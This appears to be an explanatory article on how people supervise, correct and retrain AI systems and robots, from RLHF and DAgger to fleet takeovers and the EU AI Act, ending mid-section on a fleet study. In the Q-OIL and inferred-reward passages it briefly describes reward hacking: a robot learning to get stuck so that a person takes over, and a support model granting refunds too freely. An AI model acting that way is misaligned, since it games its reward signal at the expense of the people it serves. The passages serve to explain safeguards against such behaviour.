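# Human roles in training and supervising AI systems beyond reviewing their outputs

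## Labelling, output checking and the wider roles people now have

People contribute to artificial intelligence (AI) systems both during development and in use. In machine learning, the branch of AI in which software learns its behaviour from data rather than following rules a programmer has written, people used to contribute mostly by labelling examples with correct answers before training and checking the system's outputs afterwards. Both kinds of work continue, but many systems now carry out multi-step tasks with little help. People set goals and limits for these systems, monitor them, take over when something goes wrong, and correct them in ways that can change how they behave later. When a worker corrects a system's reply to a customer, for example, the correction helps that customer and leaves a record the company can use to retrain its model.

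### Labelling, rating and checking

Suppose an online shop wants software to handle customer messages. One customer, whose lamp arrived broken, writes five weeks later to ask for a refund.

Labelling means attaching the right answer to examples before training, separately from any live task. Contractors or the shop's own staff read thousands of old customer messages and tag each as a damaged item, a late delivery and so on. The training procedure then adjusts the model until its guesses match the tags. Rahwan (2017), in *Society-in-the-Loop*, credits labelled data with the benchmarks that spurred major advances in computer vision.

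Labels cost money, and many add little, since a model learns almost nothing from its ten-thousandth plain refund request. Active learning uses the model to choose which examples a person labels. Software runs the partly trained model on the untagged messages, ranks them by how evenly the model splits its probability between tags, and sends the most uncertain ones to the labeller. The model then trains on the new labels, and the cycle repeats. The same people do the labelling as before, but in batches between rounds of training. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, describe the people in such schemes as "data-labeling oracles" and object that the method assumes people like to act as efficient labelling machines.

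Tags suit questions with one right answer, and a reply to an annoyed customer has no single right wording. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the tag with a comparison. Raters, usually paid contractors working after the model's first training and before its release, see two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score *r*. In the usual version the probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is

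1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))),

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of two points means that A wins about 88 per cent of the time. The score then serves as the reward signal, the number that further training pushes the main model to increase. A rater's judgement therefore reaches the model at second hand, stretched by the reward model to cover replies that nobody has rated.

Output validation means accepting, rejecting or correcting a model's finished output before anyone uses it. For example, the shop's model drafts a reply telling the lamp customer that returns close after 30 days. A support worker knows that the limit does not apply to damaged goods, corrects the sentence and sends the reply. The worker does this as part of the ordinary job, one reply at a time, and the customer benefits immediately. In its basic form, though, validation does not change the model, which drafts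 the same wrong sentence for another customer the next day.

Checking finished outputs works less well once the software acts as well as writes. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools over several steps. For example, it might look up an order, issue a refund and book a courier. By the time a reviewer sees its closing message, the refund has already been issued. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that output review does not reliably catch errors in such actions, and that testing before release cannot cover them because nobody can list every sequence of actions a flexible system might take. Somebody therefore has to judge the agent's steps as it takes them.

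### Three traditions behind "human in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" covers tasks ranging from labelling old messages to stopping a refund partway through. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions, in which the person does quite different jobs.

In machine learning, the loop is a training loop, and people provide input to it. In *Hybrid Intelligence*, Dellermann, Ebel and colleagues (2019) describe these people as teachers of the system, most often when developers first set up a model. Teaching can continue after release. Rahwan gives the example of an email user who helps improve the spam filter by marking a message as spam.

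A different loop, the control loop, comes from aviation. Instruments measure the state of the aircraft, and a controller acts on the readings. When the controller is an autopilot, the pilot stays in the loop to prevent harm. The pilot's corrections are meant to keep the current flight safe, not to improve the autopilot.

Crews of the American Patriot air-defence missile system have monitored it in combat without authorising each shot, although in the debate over autonomous weapons the human's role is to decide whether to fire on a target the machine has found. The system has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, and its operator can hand tasks to the computer and take them back during a battle. According to Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, crews in both Gulf wars successfully engaged ballistic missiles while monitoring the system in fully automatic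 mode. The system also fired on friendly forces, which Hawley and colleagues attribute to misclassified tracks.

The phrase "human in the loop" alone does not tell readers whether the person can stop anything. Natarajan and colleagues give two examples. In the first, a video service recommends clips and a person corrects bad recommendations, but the software still decides what to show after taking the corrections into account. In the second, a physician prescribes oral steroids for a diabetic patient's knee and software suggests reconsidering, but the physician decides. They would keep "human in the loop" for the video service and call the physician's arrangement "AI in the loop". This usefully separates the cases by who decides, though a pilot would understand "human in the loop" to mean that the person does.

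Rahwan distinguishes two reasons for involving a person. The person can spot and correct misbehaviour, and can bear the consequences when the system does harm. An organisation can achieve the second without the first by naming a responsible employee who has neither the time nor the information to correct anything.

### Sheridan's supervisor

Most of what people now do around AI agents was described decades ago. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, became interested in spacecraft so distant that signals took minutes or hours to arrive, so controllers on the ground could not steer them moment by moment. According to Hawley and colleagues, Sheridan's solution was to divide the intelligence needed for control between the people on the ground and the systems on board.

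The general name for this is supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, take the term from the supervision of staff, in which a manager gives general directions and subordinates turn them into detailed actions and report back a summary. In the strict sense, a person sets a computer's starting conditions, adjusts it from time to time and receives information from it, while the computer runs the control loop through its own sensors and machinery. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger coming and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatic closing.

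Sheridan gives the human supervisor five functions. The person plans, which includes choosing goals and a strategy, and then teaches the computer what to do. While the computer works, the person monitors it and makes small adjustments. If something goes wrong, the person intervenes by stopping the task, changing the instructions or taking over by hand. Finally, the person learns from the episode. The functions form loops of different lengths. Monitoring leads to more monitoring over short intervals, intervention usually leads back to teaching, and learning leads back to planning over much longer periods.

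Two of the five words, "teach" and "learn", are now misleading. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, uses "teach" to mean "give commands", and Sheridan and Hennessy call the same step instructing. "Learn" refers to learning by the human. An operator could reset a machine's parameters or have its software changed, and Sheridan and Hennessy even imagined a computer that kept a history of its own operation, partly so that operators could learn from it. The main thing the newer arrangements add to Sheridan's account is the use of operators' interventions as training data.

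### Supervisor, coach and risk manager

The wider roles fit into three working categories. A supervisor sets an AI system's goal, watches it work and steps in when needed. A coach tries to change how the system behaves later by giving it corrections, demonstrations or instructions. A risk manager decides what the system may do unattended, where it needs approval and what happens when it fails.

Suppose the shop now runs an AI agent that can issue refunds. A support worker tells it to clear the morning's queue under the returns policy and watches the conversations on a screen. The agent finds two orders under the lamp customer's name and starts to refund the wrong one, so the worker stops it and selects the right order. This is an intervention, a human act that interrupts, redirects or takes over from a system while it is working. Intervening is part of the supervisor's role.

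The worker then writes a note telling the agent to match the item in the complaint before paying when a customer has several orders. By writing this note, the worker has begun to coach the agent. The company can add the note to the agent's standing instructions, which changes what the agent does from the next conversation on without changing the model. Or it can add the whole episode to the data for the next round of training. This is learning from deployment, which means updating a model with data produced while it does real work for real users. Airbnb, the home-rental company, has tried a version of the second approach with its support workers.

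Somebody at the shop had already decided that the agent could pay out up to $50 on its own, that a support worker had to approve anything larger, and who would phone the customer if a payment went astray. These are a risk manager's decisions. Sheridan's ten-step scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce, divides the choices more finely. Depending on the level, the computer may carry out its suggestion only if the operator approves, give the operator a limited time to veto it, or act first and report afterwards. The worker's job is very different under each of these settings, even with the same software.

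One person often holds all three roles. The owner of a small shop might set the limit, watch the queue and write the notes in one afternoon. Mitchell and colleagues describe the ordinary user of an AI agent in a similar position, pursuing their own goal while granting permissions, checking the agent's choices for accuracy and safety, and trying to foresee consequences. They also recall Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a system can do, the less prepared its operator is to take over. Large companies tend to split the roles, and a support worker's coaching notes may then have no effect because the engineers never load them.

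The table compares the older work with the newer on four points.

| Work | When the input comes | Does it do real work? | Does it change later behaviour? | Who answers for the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling, including active learning | Before training or between rounds | No | Yes | The developer |
| Rating for RLHF | After first training, usually before release | No | Yes, through the reward model | The developer |
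| Output validation | After the output is complete | Yes | Not by itself | Whoever approves the output, and their employer |
| Supervising | While the system works | Yes | Not by itself | The supervisor and the company running the system, in unclear shares |
| Coaching | During live work or soon after | Often | Yes, if somebody feeds it back | Mainly whoever decides what enters the update |
| Managing risk | Before live work and after failures | Indirectly | It changes what the system may do, not the model | Whoever set the limits, and their employer |

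Labelling and rating used to serve only to improve the model, while validation served only to finish a task. A support worker's correction can now do both. When a worker deletes "30 days" from a draft, the edit is only validation if the company then discards the record, but it is also coaching if the company trains on it. The worker makes the same edit either way and may not know how it will be used.

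The last column is the least settled. In Rahwan's account, the people accountable may be a drone's operator, who acts within seconds, or a self-driving car's programmers, who work over years. An AI agent that keeps learning from its users involves people on both timescales. For example, it might refund the wrong order because of a bad note that another support worker wrote in spring. The worker who wrote the note, the engineer who loaded it and the supervisor who missed the error would all have contributed.

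### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The consolidated text of Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar. They must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless this is considered disproportionate under EU or national law in policing, migration, border control or asylum.

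Nearly all of this describes a supervisor. The article touches on the risk manager's work where it ties the strength of oversight to the system's risks, autonomy and context. It does not cover coaching, since no clause requires an overseer's correction to improve the system. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the article divides responsibility for automation bias unevenly between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that deploy them.

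As of December 2026 these duties do not yet apply. Under the amended *Article 113*, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of Annex III uses, so the shop's refund agent would probably fall outside them. It also gives the original starting date for these uses, 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties. One reason was that the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. By then the standards bodies had published one standard, on quality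 management, and were still working on the rest.

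## Models in which a person's input completes the task and retrains the system

The overseer in the AI Act can halt a system, but halting it does not improve it. Roboticists have developed training methods in which a person gets the robot out of trouble, software records how, and the robot trains on the recording. Developers of language models now train them in a similar way on the choices and corrections people make in office work. Each method depends on a particular kind of input from the person and fails in a different way without it.

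### Why copying an expert can fail

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is behaviour cloning. An expert performs the task repeatedly while software records each situation, or state, and the action the expert took in it. A training procedure then uses these pairs to fit a policy, which is the learned rule a robot or AI agent uses to choose its next action.

The recordings contain only the states that a competent performer gets into. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives an example from Super Mario Bros. The expert, a planning program with full access to the game's internals, always jumped over obstacles from a good distance. The cloned player sometimes got stuck against an obstacle because no recording showed how to get away from one. More recordings did not help, since they contained the same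 early jumps.

Suppose a task has *T* steps, and the policy picks a wrong action with probability *ε* in the states the expert visits. In the worst case a single slip takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every later action is wrong too. A slip at the first step spoils *T* steps, a slip at the second spoils *T* − 1, and so on. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore at most

*ε* × (*T* + (*T* − 1) + … + 1) = *εT*(*T* + 1)/2,

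which grows with the square of *T*. For *T* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01 this comes to 50.5. The exact figure for this worst case is about 37, because the sum lets a policy that has already gone wrong go wrong again. If mistakes did not lead to further mistakes, the same error rate would produce just one.

Ross and colleagues give the general bound as

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *T*²*ε*,

where *J* is the expected total cost of a run, each step costs between 0 and 1, π is the learner's policy and π\* the expert's. With the same numbers the extra term is 100. For a 100-step task that guarantees nothing, since the policy could be wrong at every step. They also cite a sequence-prediction problem due to Kääriäinen, whose formula gives about 29 mistakes at these values.

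### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's advice in the states the learner itself reaches.

1. The expert performs the task, and developers train a first policy on the recordings.
2. That policy runs the task, mistakes included.
3. For every state it reached, the expert supplies the action they would have taken there.
4. Developers add these new pairs to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
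5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 and keep the policy that does best on validation data.

In the early rounds, the expert can also control some randomly chosen steps. Otherwise, a very poor first policy may fill the dataset with states that a better policy would never reach.

For a policy that does well in its own states, the bound becomes

*J*(π) ≤ *J*(π\*) + *uTε*.

Here *ε* is the rate at which the learner disagrees with the expert in the states the learner reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the run if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The bound follows from taking a run that the expert controls throughout and handing its steps to the learner one at a time. Each handover adds cost only if the learner picks a different action from the expert, which happens with average probability *ε*, and then it adds at most *u*. The total added cost over *T*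 steps is therefore at most *uTε*.

With *T* = 100, *ε* = 0.01 and *u* = 1, the extra cost is at most 1, compared with 100 for behaviour cloning. *u* is small if the expert can get back on course within a few steps, as when a robot has nudged a cup out of place. If the robot has knocked the cup off the table, no expert can recover, so *u* can be as large as *T* and the bound is again 100.

The comparison also favours DAgger, because a 1 per cent error rate may be much harder to achieve in the messy states a learner reaches than in those an expert visits. DAgger's full guarantee adds a constant to the bound and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to *uT*, with unlimited sample runs in each. It also requires a "no-regret" training procedure, meaning one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. With only a few runs per round, the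 theorem requires on the order of *T*² rounds, or 10,000 in this example before constants. Even then, some policy must fit the collected data well, so *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, warns against reading the bounds as a promise about performance from finite data. In practice, DAgger can need far fewer rounds. Ross and colleagues used it with a human expert in a kart-racing game, and after 15 rounds they had a policy that never fell off the track.

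Later theory has narrowed DAgger's advantage. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that cloning's error can grow linearly with *T* rather than quadratically when the policy is trained with a logarithmic loss, which penalises it more heavily the less probability it gave to the expert's action. This result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same state, that the learner uses one policy at every step, and that the policy is flexible enough to represent the expert. Without further assumptions, no interactive method can improve on this in general if expert help is measured by the number of complete runs.

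An expert who is answering questions, however, need not annotate a complete run. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) count the expert's effort state by state and prove that interaction helps when mistakes are easy to recover from. For example, if a run can earn at most 100 points and recovering from a mistake loses at most 1, the interactive method has the better guarantee as long as answering one question takes the expert much less effort than demonstrating 100 steps. Counting by state seems more realistic, although the "experts" in their experiments were trained neural networks, so the experiments did not test whether people tire of answering questions.

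Some failures are not caused by compounding errors. *A Systematic Study of Behavioral Cloning for Scientific Data Annotation* (2026) reports two animal-tracking tasks on which a cloned model scored 0 per cent both before and after DAgger training on 50 runs per task. The model had not learned either task well enough for so few corrections to help.

DAgger needs an expert who can name the right action in any state, including states they would never have reached themselves. Its guarantee is relative to that expert, so if the expert is clumsy, DAgger can produce an equally clumsy policy and still satisfy the bound.

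### Taking over a live task

In basic DAgger, the expert is still only labelling data. The expert's answers go into the dataset, but the robot does not act on them, so they do not complete the task. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that collecting answers this way also makes them worse. People steer by watching how the vehicle responds. If their steering has no effect, or if control switches at random between them and the policy, the controls seem to lag and people change how they drive.

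In HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger), the policy drives the car until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then takes sole control, brings the car back to safety, and hands it back. Software adds the person's actions during the recovery to the training data, so the same actions keep the car safe and help train the next policy. The method gets no labels for steps where the person doesn't intervene. Kelly and colleagues rule it out for settings where a person cannot notice danger quickly.

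Sirius, a system for robot arms, extends this to continuous deployment. After each round it updates its data by the rule

D(i+1) = D(i) ∪ D′,

where D(i) is everything it held before, D′ is the newly recorded work, and ∪ means pooling the two. Deployment and training run side by side, so the robot works under the latest finished policy while the next one trains.

Most of D′ shows the robot doing routine things, and some of it shows the robot about to fail. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) therefore sorts the recorded steps into four classes and weights each step by its class's intended share of training divided by that class's share of the data. Takeovers make up half of the training, whatever their share of the data. Steps just before a takeover get no weight, on the reasoning that the person stepped in because those steps were bad. The original demonstrations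 keep the share they have in the data, and ordinary robot steps make up the rest. The table shows the calculation for an invented dataset.

| Class of step | Share of data | Share of training | Weight per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 10% | 10% | 1 |
| Human takeovers | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot steps just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 75% | 40% | 0.53 |

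"Just before" means the last 15 robot actions, or about two seconds, which was the average reaction time Liu and colleagues observed. They had one operator per task, and they acknowledge that the results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk. An operator who takes four seconds to react would leave roughly two seconds of bad behaviour among the ordinary robot steps, and the next policy would learn to copy it. If the operator steps in too early, the system would throw away good steps. If the operator misses a clumsy movement altogether, the system would treat it as an ordinary step.

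Pooling and retraining also take time, and the robot keeps making the same mistake until the next round of training ends. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) describes a way to shorten this wait, in which developers keep the main policy fixed and train a small add-on, called a residual, that adjusts its actions. The system updates the residual after each episode in which the operator takes over, while the operator is still at work.

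All of these methods imitate what the person did during the takeover, which may be the wrong thing for the system to learn. For example, a safety driver is right to brake hard just before a collision, but the car should learn to avoid getting into that situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which gives this example, trains on the fact that a takeover happened. The step that led to the takeover earns a reward of −1 and every other step earns 0, so reinforcement learning looks for behaviour that makes takeovers rare. The person no longer has to perform the task well, and the robot may become better at it than they are. However, they do have to step in at the right moments, because the robot learns from the timing. If they step in at random, it learns to avoid harmless situations.

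*Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks and recorded about 200,000 steps. The robot's latest action was about as good when people took over as when they did not, but before takeovers the robot had stopped making progress. The corrections were worse than ordinary demonstrations, and the robot's final policy often preferred a different action from the person's, for example where an object can be grasped from either side. Although the group was small and the robot simulated, these results count against treating takeovers as examples of ideal behavior and against assuming that people react to single bad actions. The second point does not necessarily rule out RLIF, because reinforcement learning can spread a penalty back over earlier steps.

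Teegavarapu and colleagues use takeovers as hints instead. The robot earns a bonus for the steps the person took, which encourages it to explore in that direction without forcing it to copy them. But reinforcement learning normally passes some credit for a reward back to the actions that led up to it, so the bonus could also reinforce the actions that got the robot into trouble. The robot could then learn to get stuck so that a person will take over. That would be reward hacking, which means raising the reward signal without doing what it was meant to measure. Their method, Q-OIL, prevents this by keeping two estimates of future reward. It uses the estimate that includes the bonus to guide the policy, but passes credit backwards only through the estimate that excludes it.

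### Sharing a few people among many robots

A robot saves little labour if a person has to watch it all day. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022) consider *M* people looking after *N* robots, where *N* is much larger than *M* and all the robots share one policy. Software gives each robot a priority score at every time step and assigns people by a fixed rule. People stay with their robot while they are resetting it or until they have controlled it remotely for a minimum period. After that period, they stay only if the robot still ranks high enough. Anyone who is free goes to the highest-scoring robot that nobody is helping, but robots with a score of zero are not assigned anyone.

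The scoring can vary. Hoque and colleagues propose ranking robots that have stopped and need a physical reset first, then robots whose policy is uncertain about the next action, then robots likely to fail soon. Suppose two people look after four robots, of which one has jammed, one has an uncertain policy, one is likely to drop its load soon and one is working normally. One person resets the jammed robot and the other steers the one with the uncertain policy. The third robot has to wait, and may drop its load in the meantime.

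The rule changes at the start of deployment, when jammed robots get a score of zero and stand idle. A reset only gets a robot back to work, whereas remote control also adds to the training data. Hoque and colleagues prefer to use people's time to teach the policy while it is poor. Completing the task and retraining the system can thus compete for people's time, and a company with orders to fill might well choose differently.

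They measure the result as return on human effort, the expected value of

(*M*/*N*) × total reward / (1 + total human time).

If 10 people and 100 robots complete 500 tasks, each worth 1, with 49 units of human help, the return is 10/100 × 500/(1 + 49) = 1. With 99 units of help, it falls to 0.5. Help is measured as the time a person is assigned to a robot, so time spent waiting for a call does not lower the return. A broken product lowers it only through lost reward and the time spent on the reset.

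Of these proposals, Fleet-DAgger makes the most idealised assumptions about people. It assumes that supervisors are interchangeable, understand any robot's situation at once and lose no time switching between robots. A real person who needs half a minute to understand a new scene would often be too late to help a robot that was about to fail. Hoque and colleagues list these assumptions as limitations, and in their simulations trained software stood in for the supervisors. When real people supervised robot arms pushing blocks, the uncertainty score worked less well. People chose freely among equally good moves, so the policy's uncertainty was high in states where it needed no help.

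In Sirius-Fleet, a successor to Sirius, the alarm that calls for human help also learns from people. *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a single model trained to predict how a scene will develop and two detectors that examine the prediction. One looks for resemblance to the moments before past takeovers, and the other looks for unfamiliar scenes. If either raises an alarm, the system calls a person, who decides whether to take over. People must watch everything in the first round because there are no takeovers to learn from yet. For each task, the system flags scenes as unfamiliar less readily as the share of human control falls, on the assumption that fewer takeovers mean a better policy. But takeovers could also fall because the operator is less attentive, in which case the system would respond to missed errors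 by calling for help less often.

People may eventually stop supplying actions. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a project with up to 96 robots in which demonstrations and takeovers train only the starting policy. After that, operators mark each run as a success or a failure and reset the scene. When a run fails, software searches successful runs by any robot in the fleet for moments similar to the last few seconds before the failure, and trains the policy more heavily on what the robots did in those moments. The operators are close to being labellers again, although the runs they label are live work.

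### Three routes from office work to training data

A language model that acts over many steps has the same problem as the cloned Mario player, since each mistake becomes part of the history it uses to choose its next action. DAgger-style training applies here too, but the expert is often another model. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), a stronger model takes over from a weaker one at a random point in a programming task, and developers train the weaker one on the result. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) also mixes a teacher model's actions into the learner's runs. People contribute mainly through what they do with a model's replies while doing their own work. The table shows three ways their actions can become training data, using a shop's support desk as the example.

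| Route | What the record contains | How training can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Preference pair | A customer's message, the reply the worker preferred and the reply they passed over | Make the preferred reply more likely relative to the other |
| User edit | The message, the model's draft and the version the worker sent | Imitate the sent version, or treat it as preferred to the draft |
| Inferred reward | The message, the reply and a number computed from what people did with it | Make high-scoring replies more likely |

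*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot at Airbnb in which support workers choose between pairs of replies, as annotators do in RLHF, but while a customer is waiting. Each worker sees two suggested replies in random order and marks one as slightly better, better or significantly better. Airbnb trains the model on these pairs using ORPO, which doesn't need a separate reward model. ORPO trains the model to imitate the preferred reply and also raises the odds of that reply relative to the rejected one.

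Comparing two replies does not show whether either is good. If both drafts wrongly tell the lamp customer that returns have closed, the worker can only choose the more polite one. Zhao and colleagues therefore also ask whether the worker used the reply and why, whether the documents behind it were relevant, and what information was missing. These questions matter because training on clear preferences alone made replies more helpful but their citations less accurate.

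User edits contain more information, because they show what the worker wanted. They also resemble DAgger's labels in that they correct drafts the model actually produced. However, they don't include the reason for the change. When a worker changes "returns close after 30 days" to "we can still refund your lamp", the model might learn that damaged goods are exempt, or it might learn to waive the limit for anyone who complains. Some edits are matters of taste, and crude measures of an edit's importance can mislead. Counting changed words, for example, would make a rewritten greeting look like a worse fault than a missing "not". Unchanged text is also ambiguous, because the worker may have approved it or never read it. And if an AI agent has refunded the wrong order, an edit to its closing message does not show which step went wrong.

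Inferred rewards require the least effort from people, because software derives the reward signal from things they already do, such as sending a draft, dismissing it or reopening a case. Cursor, a coding tool, trains on signals of this kind. The reward values the developer chooses determine how cautious the model becomes. If an accepted suggestion earns 1, a dismissed one earns −3 and staying silent earns 0, a suggestion with probability *p* of being accepted has an expected reward of *p* − 3(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above 75 per cent. If a dismissal earns −1 instead, the expected reward is positive whenever *p* is above 50 per cent, so the model learns to make suggestions it is less sure of.

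The number contains neither the right answer nor the reason for the person's reaction, and it encourages reward hacking. Drafts that grant every refund will seldom annoy customers, and a busy worker may well send them unchanged. So a model could get more reward by granting refunds too freely, even though nobody had decided to change the returns policy. Developers can subtract the cost of refunds from the reward, but only after somebody has noticed the problem.

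Inattention also harms each route differently. A worker who picks between two replies at random adds noise, which more data can average out, though always picking the longer one would teach the model to write long replies. Sending drafts unread is worse because the system records each one as a success, so more data of this kind only reinforces any mistakes in the drafts.

### Changing the model or changing what it reads

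The three routes usually end by changing the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. A note like the one about customers with several orders changes only the text the model receives, not the weights. A company can add the note to the standing instructions, save it in a memory that the system retrieves later, or put a new document in a knowledge base that the system searches before it replies.

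Written changes take effect quickly, and a manager can read a note, see who wrote it and delete it if it is wrong. But a note helps only if the system includes it at the right moment and the model follows it, and neither is certain once there are thousands of notes. DAgger's guarantee does not cover notes, because it applies to a policy retrained on the expert's answers.

Retraining takes longer and costs more, but it can teach things that are hard to put into words, such as how to calm an angry customer or how hard to grip a cup. It also affects cases other than the one that prompted it, for better or worse. Airbnb retrains on a mixture of old and new records, because training on new records alone made its models worse on both older and newer cases. It also adjusts only a small set of added weights, much as the residual method in robotics leaves the main policy fixed. This saves computing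 power, but nobody can read the added weights as they would a note. To undo one bad lesson, engineers normally have to restore an earlier version of the model or retrain without the records that caused the problem.

A single report from a worker can both complete a task and help retrain the system. If an Airbnb support worker flags a policy that the system failed to find, the company can use the flag to train the component that searches for documents. If the policy was never written down, somebody has to write it first, because retraining on the existing documents won't supply it.

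Disagreements between workers are also easier to spot in written notes than in a trained model. Suppose one worker at the shop refunds broken lamps on request and another always asks for a photograph. A model trained on both may ask only some customers for a photograph, for no reason anyone can find. If the workers write notes instead, the model may behave just as erratically, but a manager who reads the notes can see the contradiction and choose a rule.

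## Controlled experiments with robots that learn from human takeovers

To test whether a robot learns from human takeovers, researchers retrain its policy on the recorded takeovers, let it work without help, and compare its success rate with that of policies trained in other ways. In the largest study described here, training on takeovers raised the average success rate on five tasks from 36 to 81 per cent, and the robots' own trials then raised it to 97 per cent. It is less clear that people end up with less work, because the studies mostly count only part of what they do.

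### Experiments from 2022 to 2024

Liu and colleagues tested Sirius, the system that devotes half of its training to takeovers, on two simulated and two real manipulation tasks. They report a success rate 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real hardware than the best earlier methods. One of those methods also learned from takeovers but weighted them more simply, so the comparison is better evidence about how to weight takeovers than about whether to use them. Most of the recorded work was also unnecessary, since a policy trained with 15 per cent of the full storage did as well or better.

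Liu and colleagues also report less human work than with the earlier methods. They define workload as the expected share of steps that a person controls. This measure excludes time spent watching the robot, which a Sirius operator has to do constantly.

In simulations of 100 robots, Hoque and colleagues' Fleet-DAgger achieved up to 8.8 times the return on human effort of other methods for assigning people to robots. Trained software played the supervisors, so this result shows the value of a good assignment rule but is not evidence about human attention. People supervised the robots in tests of Sirius-Fleet, and the system reportedly asked for help less often as the rounds went on. Part of that decline is by design, because the alarm becomes less sensitive as takeovers fall. Fewer requests therefore count as progress only if the robots also succeed more often on their own.

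### Corrections and practice in π\*0.6

More recent work combines takeovers with trials that the robot completes or fails alone. In the blog post *π\*0.6* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence compares its approach to the way a person learns to assemble boxes. A teacher first shows the learner the basics, then corrects the learner's mistakes, and finally the learner practises alone. The accompanying paper, *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments in which two-armed robots folded laundry, made espresso and assembled cardboard boxes.

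In their method, RECAP, a person first marks each run as a success or a failure. Developers use these marks to train a second model to predict how far the robot is from finishing. An action gets a positive tag if it improves the forecast by enough and a negative tag otherwise. Human corrections always get a positive tag, which assumes that experts always correct well. The policy trains on all the actions with their tags, and when the robot is in use, the policy receives the positive tag as an instruction to act well.

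The table shows the data for each task and the change in throughput (successful runs per hour). Each experiment starts with a policy already trained on demonstrations of the task.

| Task | Robot's own runs | Runs with corrections | Change in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-shirts and shorts | 300 in each of two rounds | None | Up by about half |
| Eleven types of laundry | 450 | 287 | More than doubled |
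| Espresso | 414 in one round | 429 in one round | More than doubled |
| Boxes | 600 in each of two rounds | 360 in each of two rounds | Doubled, after a drop in the first round |

The failure rate also fell by about half on the diverse laundry and espresso tasks. The final success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except diverse laundry, which the researchers scored on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

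Corrections during the two rounds contributed nothing to the T-shirt result. Most of the improvement was in speed, since the robot already succeeded nearly every time after the demonstrations. Amin and colleagues found that corrections became hard to give as the robot approached the speed of the person who had recorded the demonstrations. An operator can stop a robot from dropping a cup, but can hardly take over to show it how to fold slightly faster. They conclude that corrections mainly fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not have tried, while the robot refines the details through its own runs.

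Their other tests separate the two sources less clearly. In one, the robot had to fold a T-shirt with the collar facing up, starting from a position in which it often failed. After two rounds it succeeded 97 per cent of the time. The paper's main text attributes this to learning without any interventions, but its appendix lists 658 runs with corrections for the same test, so the result is not a clean measure of what a robot learns alone. For the boxes, too, the main text describes the 600 runs per round as autonomous, but the appendix calls them demonstrations.

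The version of *π\*0.6* published in July 2026 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) adds a more direct comparison on T-shirts and shorts. A policy trained only on demonstrations and corrections did worse than one also trained on the robot's own runs. So the robot's own runs added something that corrections did not, at least on an easy task where few large mistakes remained. The relative value of corrections and the robot's own runs might be different for espresso, where a dropped filter holder ends the run.

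The training method matters as well as the data. When Amin and colleagues trained on the same T-shirt data with two established reinforcement learning methods, neither improved much on the starting policy. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, a 2026 study of humanoid robots for shops, adapts RECAP to a different model and likewise pools demonstrations, corrections and the robot's own runs. Pooling makes good use of scarce data, but results from the whole pool cannot show which type of data produced the gain.

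### Takeovers across a fleet of robots

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, the study with up to 96 robots, has clearer figures because the researchers tested the policy before and after the takeovers. The team, from Tsinghua University and the companies AgiBot and Infinigence AI, used AgiBot's two-armed robots for five tabletop tasks. The policy learned first from demonstrations, then from takeovers by operators watching the robots (multi-robot HG-DAgger), and finally from the robots' own successful runs, with extra weight on moments that resembled those leading up to a failure.

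After each stage, the team tested the policy on two robots that had supplied no training data. Each robot made 60 attempts per task without help. For comparison, six people controlled the robots remotely and made 20 attempts each.

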